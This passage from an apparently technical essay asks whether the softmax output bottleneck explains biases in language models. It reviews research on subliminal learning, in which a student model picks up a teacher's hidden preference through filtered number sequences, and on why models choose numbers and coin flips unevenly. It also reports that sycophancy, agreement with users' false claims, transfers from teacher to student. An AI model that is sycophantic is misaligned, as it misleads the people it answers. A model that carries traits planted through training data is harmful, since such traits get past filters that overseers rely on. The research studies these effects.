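For a real model, the test is whether Wᵀ(p* − p̂) is much closer to zero than it would be for a random error. A pure bottleneck error has no visible part, meaning that none of it gets back through the output layer to the rest of the network. But a random error's visible part is also small, only about √(d/V) of the error's length, or 0.10 for Qwen3.5 4B and 0.21 for Kimi K3. Godey and Artzi's cosines for the training signal are in the same range, so they don't suggest that models satisfy the matching condition.

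A visible share well below √(d/V) would be evidence for the bottleneck. A share near √(d/V) is ambiguous, because a poor hidden state that only shifts probability between two tokens typically gives about the same value. Real errors are concentrated on certain tokens, so shuffling the measured errors among tokens of similar frequency would give a better baseline than √(d/V).

The test also requires very accurate knowledge of p*. If a model spreads an excess of 1% evenly over 1,000 tokens, this part of the error has a length of only 0.0003. When many tokens are plausible, the noise in frequencies estimated from n occurrences of a context has a length of about 1/√n, so reducing it to 0.0003 takes about ten million occurrences. An artificial language would avoid this problem. For example, one could train a narrow model on text generated by a wider one, whose probabilities are known exactly.

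### Tokens that rise together

The log-odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their rows in the output matrix, so similar rows limit the ratio of the tokens' probabilities. If the two rows are 0.1 apart and the hidden state h has length 20, the log-odds are at most 2, so neither token can be more than 7.4 times as likely as the other. When the two tokens share nearly all the probability, the less likely one must therefore get at least about 12%.

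The probabilities of tokens with similar rows also tend to change together. Adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the logit of every token i by wᵢ·v. Suppose v points along the row for "owl" and raises its logit by 10. If another token's row has the same length and a cosine of 0.2 to the "owl" row, its logit rises by 2. Its probability relative to tokens whose rows are perpendicular to v is then multiplied by 7.4.

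This kind of link was later proposed as an explanation for a strange result in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025). A "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too. The teacher typically got its preference from a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation), which the student never received. A filter removed everything except numbers from the training data.

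Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that the softmax bottleneck forces unrelated tokens to share directions in W, which they call token entanglement. Making "owl" more likely would then also make a number such as "087" more likely, so the teacher would generate that number slightly more often. Training the student to generate that number would in turn make "owl" more likely.

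When a system prompt told Qwen 2.5 7B to love the number 23, the model's probability of naming the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90% without any training. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers worked for 7, and the two methods often succeeded with the same animals. For most animals, the linked numbers were also more common in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals.

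In another test, Zur and colleagues excluded tokens with a probability below 5% when the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, generated its numbers. The student then acquired the owl preference about 28% of the time, down from 60%. They conclude that unlikely tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

These results show that animals and numbers are linked somewhere in the model, but not that the link is in the output layer. A number in the prompt enters through the input embeddings and passes through every layer before W is used. The bottleneck also does not force a link between any particular pair of tokens. If the rows of W for "owl" and "087" differ, some hidden state raises "owl" without raising "087". When d is much smaller than V, links are unavoidable only among large sets of tokens. Zur and colleagues also attribute the small probabilities on unrelated tokens to the bottleneck,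 but a softmax gives every token some probability at any hidden size.

### How much depends on the output rows

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested whether similarity between output rows predicts which number prompts make which animals more likely, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. The correlation between row similarity and the effect of the number prompt was 0.188 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.108 in the 70B model, where row similarity accounts for about 1% of the variation. The 70B model's hidden state is twice as long, so the correlation should fall if the bottleneck caused the links between numbers and animals, but the rest of the network also differs.

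Another of Velmurugan's experiments suggests that much of the link forms earlier in the network. Velmurugan gave a model two prompts with different favorite numbers and, halfway through the layers, copied the hidden state at the final position from one to the other. In the 70B model, the animal scores then mostly followed the prompt that supplied the state, with a coefficient of 0.77 on a scale where 1 means complete control, so that state already contained most of what determined the scores. In the 8B model, the coefficient was 0.04.

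Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, found a case where the output rows clearly matter. Madl trained a teacher to favor one token, such as "seven", and then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every other token. In Pythia 410M, the student's probability for the omitted token rose from 0.007% to about 50%.

The increase came from tokens with similar rows. For "seven", these were other number words, such as "eight", "nine" and "six". When Madl also left the 100 most similar tokens out of the comparison, the student's probability of "seven" reached only 3%. Leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency made no difference. Making the row for "seven" perpendicular to its neighbors' rows reduced the effect to below 0.1%, while a similar change in random directions left it unchanged.

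In a further experiment, in which no teacher favored the token, Madl trained a student to give an extra 20% of the probability to the token's neighbors, and the token itself rose to 7%. When the extra 20% went to random tokens instead, the token stayed at 0.02% or less. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that probability can leak to a token through similar output rows.

Madl attributes this to the softmax bottleneck, arguing that a low-rank output matrix forces rows to share directions. The experiments don't establish that the bottleneck is the cause. A model with d as large as V could also learn similar rows for "seven" and "eight", because they appear in similar contexts, and its probabilities would leak in the same way. The effect was just as strong in Pythia 6.9B, at 54%, although its hidden state is four times as long. Madl acknowledges that this doesn't fit a simple account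 in which the effect fades as d/V grows.

Two versions of Pythia 410M from separate training runs also shared most of each token's 40 nearest neighbors, with an average overlap of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a lack of space had pushed unrelated tokens together, the groupings would probably differ between runs, so the shared neighbors more likely reflect how people use the words.

It is less clear how much this leak contributes to learning an animal preference from numbers. Madl tested for a digit preference in students trained on number sequences. The effect was small, with an average probability of 1.7%, but it again disappeared after the change to the digit's row. Madl doesn't claim that similar rows are the main cause in that setting.

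Velmurugan also failed to find the link in two small Qwen3 models. Their tokenizer splits numbers into several tokens, so Velmurugan added up the log-probabilities of the digits. For three-digit numbers, the correlation between the effect of animals on numbers and the effect of numbers on animals was about −0.05 in both models.

### The effect of the fine-tuning method

How strongly a student picks up a preference from numbers depends heavily on how it is trained. Most experiments with open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each. The rank r is the number of columns in the first narrow matrix, and a lower rank restricts the change more. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

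*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning, but it used the same learning rate at every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the learning rate for each rank and found that the effect fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

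Full fine-tuning can transfer the preference too, but Feng and colleagues found that it took orders of magnitude more examples than rank-2 LoRA. Repeating a small dataset was less effective than adding new examples. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the effect at high ranks. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which used a Qwen3 model that also processes images, the result depended less on rank. The log-probability of the teacher's preferred answer rose by 3.87 nats at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256.

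The softmax bottleneck can't explain these differences by itself, because d and V were the same throughout. In Feng and colleagues' LoRA runs, W was also the same, since the added matrices changed only the attention and feed-forward layers. At most, W determines which tokens' probabilities rise together once training has changed the hidden state.

This would fit with *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, which traces the effect to a single vector that the student learns to add to its internal states. A student with a low rank has few ways to change its number predictions, so it may fit them by adding one vector in every context. That vector would then raise the probabilities of all the tokens whose rows in W point in a similar direction. Madl found such a pattern, in which one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's logit rose. A less restricted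 student could fit the numbers without such a broad change.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) compared training only the input embeddings with training only W, which has the same number of parameters. Training the embeddings strengthened subliminal learning, but training W had no comparable effect. This suggests that subliminal learning does not usually work through changes to W, though a fixed W could still link tokens. Madl found that the leak to "seven" was just as large when W stayed fixed.

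The preference may also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. With rank 8, the trained model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favorite animals under the same prompt but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, although the output matrix was the same in both cases.

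### Coins, digits and answer letters

Chatbots are bad at choosing at random, but the bottleneck is a poor explanation for this because a model can set the odds among a few tokens freely. An even split requires one equation for a coin flip, three for four answer letters, and 99 for the integers from 1 to 100 if each is a single token. These numbers are all below the rough estimate of 167 tokens for a random output matrix with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

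Digits occur in similar contexts, so their rows in the output matrix are probably similar. Similar rows tend to produce similar probabilities, which makes an even split among the digits easier. A strong preference for one digit requires a hidden state that separates its row from the others.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) illustrates how strong these preferences can be. It asked a model 200 times in each format for a uniformly random answer.

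| Request | Equations for an even split | Most common answer | Its share | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 | heads | 85% | 50% |
| Integer from 1 to 10 | 9 | 7 | 97% | 10% |
| Letter of the alphabet | 25 | G | 47% | 3.8% |
| Integer from 1 to 100 | 99 | 42 | 78% | 1% |

If the other nine integers from 1 to 10 share the remaining 3% evenly, 7 is about 290 times as likely as each of them. When the prompt excluded 42, 37 made up 52% of the model's answers, so the problem is not specific to the token for 42.

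The bias also changes with the wording. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models to output 0 or 1 with a given probability. They tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1 and drew 100 answers for each. Dividing their error totals by 101 gives the average gap between the requested probability and the observed frequency:

| Model | Prompt gives only the probability of 1 | Only the probability of 0 | Both, in one order | Both, in the other order |
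|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 points | 25 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 18 | 30 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

Chance alone would give a perfect sampler an average gap of about 3 points. The best wording differed between models. Xiao and colleagues then gave the models a sample from a fair coin and asked them to accept or reject it with the probability that would produce the right distribution. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the average gap over all four wordings from 20 points to 6. The output layer is the same for both tasks, so it can't have made the direct answers so uneven.

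*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that when Kimi K2.5 was asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, its answers were nearly uniform in English but collapsed completely in Chinese. Most models were close to uniform when choosing among the 10,000 possible four-digit PINs. A limit on the number of options a model can balance would instead make choices less uniform as the options increase, though a model can also choose a PIN digit by digit, with only ten options at each step.

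Training data alone can create a preference for a particular answer letter. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether a teacher model's preference for a letter in multiple-choice questions would pass to a student model through unrelated data. The preference transferred in 7 of 8 models, with shifts from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points.

### Base models and their assistant versions

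A base model and the assistant trained from it usually have the same hidden size and vocabulary. If the base model can spread its probability over several digits, an output layer of that size is wide enough to do so. A large difference between the two models' digit probabilities must then come from the additional training.

West and Potts (2025) made this comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using Llama 3.1 at two sizes. They tested the base model, Meta's assistant version and three versions from the Tulu project. Tulu-SFT learned only from example answers, Tulu-DPO also learned from comparisons between answers, and Tulu-Full added reinforcement learning.

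They prompted each model 1,500 times, drawing one integer from 0 to 10 each time. The assistants strongly favored 7, and Meta's version chose it most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which is larger for less even distributions, was typically about ten times as high for the assistants as for the base models. The assistants remained less uniform even when their temperature was raised until their entropy at least matched the base models', so their distributions were not just sharper versions of the base models' distributions.

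The 70B models were less even than the 8B models in every version, including the base model. The 70B models' hidden states are twice as long, so an error caused by the bottleneck should have been smaller in them.

West and Potts also asked the models for sequences of ten integers and had them play two games, rock paper scissors and a hiding game with seven places. The opponent in both games was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and chose the best reply. The game scores below are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. A perfectly random player would score 0 in rock paper scissors and 71 in the hiding game.

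| Version | Unevenness of sequences, 8B / 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B / 70B | Hiding, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.9 / 29.2 | −21.6 / −15.0 | 33.8 / 51.0 |
| Meta's assistant | 115.1 / 43.6 | −36.9 / −50.1 | −13.0 / −38.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | 52.3 / 21.8 | −25.4 / −21.3 | −18.2 / 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | 100.8 / 22.9 | −34.9 / −34.0 | −50.0 / −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | 129.1 / 18.3 | −40.1 / −33.6 | −55.2 / −33.6 |

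The base model did best in both games at both sizes. At 70B, all three Tulu assistants' sequences were more even than the base model's, but only because the assistants avoided repeating numbers. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as truly random sequences do, while every assistant's most often had none. Only about one in 650 random sequences of ten integers from 0 to 10 has no repeats.

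The pattern also appears in models other than Llama. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models' number choices before and after instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models with usable results, the choices were less uniform after tuning. Tuned models picking a number from 1 to 10 chose 7 most often in 28 of 33 test conditions.

In West and Potts' tests, though, 7 was also the base models' most common choice, so instruction tuning isn't the only source of the preference. People favor 7 when they try to choose at random, so it is probably too common in human text as well. Part of a base model's preference for 7 may therefore be accurate, because its p* is the distribution of that text and not a uniform one.

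Later training could amplify the preference because it usually scores answers one at a time. If a single 7 scores as well as a single 3, the model is not rewarded for choosing them equally often. This would fit the results for single integers, where Tulu-SFT was the least uneven of the assistants, but West and Potts did not test the explanation directly.

The output layer can still affect how a trained preference appears. Madl found that the assistant version of OLMo 2 1B gave more probability to words such as "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid" than the base model did. Making a word's output-layer row perpendicular to its neighbors' rows removed nearly all of the increase for that word. Training caused the shift, but similar rows seem to have spread it to related words. The measurement was too unstable to confirm this at 7B.

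### Opinions and manner

Errors on particular tokens can't easily explain a model's opinion, because the model can express that opinion in very different words. A model that answers "yes" to "Is tea better than coffee?" and "no" to "Is coffee better than tea?" favors tea both times, using opposite tokens. An error that always gave "yes" too much probability would instead favor tea in the first answer and coffee in the second.

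Madl used a similar comparison to measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Madl subtracted the change in agreement with true claims from the change in agreement with false ones, so that a general increase in "yes" would cancel out. A student acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even though the training comparison left out the words that directly expressed agreement or correction. Further tests traced most of the behavior to the network below the output layer.

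A bias that persists across languages is weaker evidence of a stable opinion than one that persists when the question is reversed. Training tends to give translations similar rows in the output layer, and Madl found a foreign word for "eagle" among the neighbors of "owl". Excess probability on one word could therefore recur in another language even if the model has no stable opinion. A model's biases may also fail to persist across languages, as the difference between Kimi K2.5's answers in English and Chinese shows.

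Versions of the same model can also write in different styles. West and Potts had the 70B models write four-line poems and asked people to compare them. The base model won all four comparisons for originality and none for pleasantness. Of five poems about coffee from one assistant version, three opened with the same line and the other two shared another. The base model's five poems all opened differently. Both models have output layers of the same size, so the rank limit can't explain the assistant's repetition.

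### Errors over sequences and errors in learning

Some biases appear only over many tokens, and the output layer may contribute to these. Suppose a model overestimates the log-probability of one style relative to another by 0.01 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, the error adds up to 2 nats, which makes a text in the first style 7.4 times too likely relative to an equally long text in the second.

The bottleneck could cause errors in the probabilities of whole sequences only if its errors on individual tokens were consistently in the same direction. A fully trained model with a narrow output layer has to balance its overestimates of a token in some contexts with underestimates in others, so many of these errors should cancel over varied text. They could still accumulate in a long document that stays on one subject. But LeBrun and colleagues' results show that errors over whole sequences also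 occur when the rank limit has no effect.

The method of scoring sequences can also create a false pattern. In the two Qwen3 models, Velmurugan found positive correlations between animals and numbers (0.10 and 0.23) after averaging the log-probability per token and pooling numbers of different lengths. Controlling for length made both correlations slightly negative, so the apparent link came from differences between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

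A narrow output layer may also cause errors by weakening the training signal, even if the model could express the right distribution. These errors would shrink with a larger d, but they wouldn't have to satisfy the matching condition. They could affect tokens whose odds the model is free to set, so counting equations doesn't rule them out for coins and digits.

Still, this seems unlikely to explain the preference for 7, because the base models learned through an equally narrow layer and their choices were much more even. In Llama 3.1 70B, Godey and Artzi found that the output layer greatly weakened the five to ten largest parts of the training signal but preserved some of their original pattern. It distorted the many small parts more. Errors in learning are therefore more plausible for rare tokens than for a choice between heads and tails.

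### Noise, character or architecture

The preference for 7 recurs across too many models to be noise from individual training runs. Chance may have more influence on which number a model favors from a larger range. In the tests with integers from 1 to 100, five other model families each had a different favorite (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1). These differences could also come from the training data, and only repeated runs like those Izzo compared could distinguish chance from the training data as the cause.

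A stable character would better explain a tendency that persists when the wording, the language and the possible answers change. Uneven coin flips don't meet this standard. Sycophancy comes closer, because it depends on whether a claim is true rather than on a few particular words. The wolf preference looked overwhelming under one system prompt and vanished under another, which shows why it's important to vary the setting too.

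Recurring errors alone are not enough to conclude that a model has a character, because a shared corpus, a shared training method or a fixed output matrix would also make errors recur. The softmax bottleneck doesn't rule out a character either, because the rank limit leaves thousands of dimensions in which training can create a lasting tendency. A model can have such a tendency as well as errors from its output layer, and removing the rank limit would not remove the tendency.

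The rank limit should cause no error in some of the cases below, so the biases seen there point to another cause. The bottleneck is most plausible as a cause of the bias in the last row.

| Bias | Expected if the bottleneck is the cause | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Probability leaks to "seven" from similar words | Depends on similar rows and shrinks as d grows | Depends on similar rows but is as strong in a larger Pythia model (Madl) |
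| Numbers in a prompt favor certain animals | Follows the similarity of output rows | Correlation of 0.188 at 8B and 0.108 at 70B (Velmurugan) |
| Students learn a love of cats from numbers | No difference between fine-tuning methods from the limit alone | 87% with LoRA at rank 1, 3% with full fine-tuning (Feng and colleagues) |
| Uneven coin flips | No error, since the odds are free | Average gaps of 12 to 30 points, depending on model and wording (Xiao and colleagues) |
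| Preference for 7 | No error, and no difference between base and assistant | Much stronger in assistants than in base models (West and Potts) |
| Preference for an answer letter | No error, since the odds are free | Passes through training data in 7 of 8 models (*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*) |
| More hedging words in an assistant | No difference from the limit alone, but similar words rise together | Training raises them, and similar rows spread the increase at 1B (Madl) |
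| Agreement with false claims | Similar change for true claims | Larger change for false claims, mostly from below the output layer (Madl) |
| Too much probability on garbled sequences | No error if the output layer can express the target | Occurs anyway (LeBrun and colleagues) |
| Wrong relative probabilities among unlikely tokens | Errors follow W and satisfy the matching condition | Small gains from using W to choose which GPT-2 tokens to discard (Finlayson and colleagues) |
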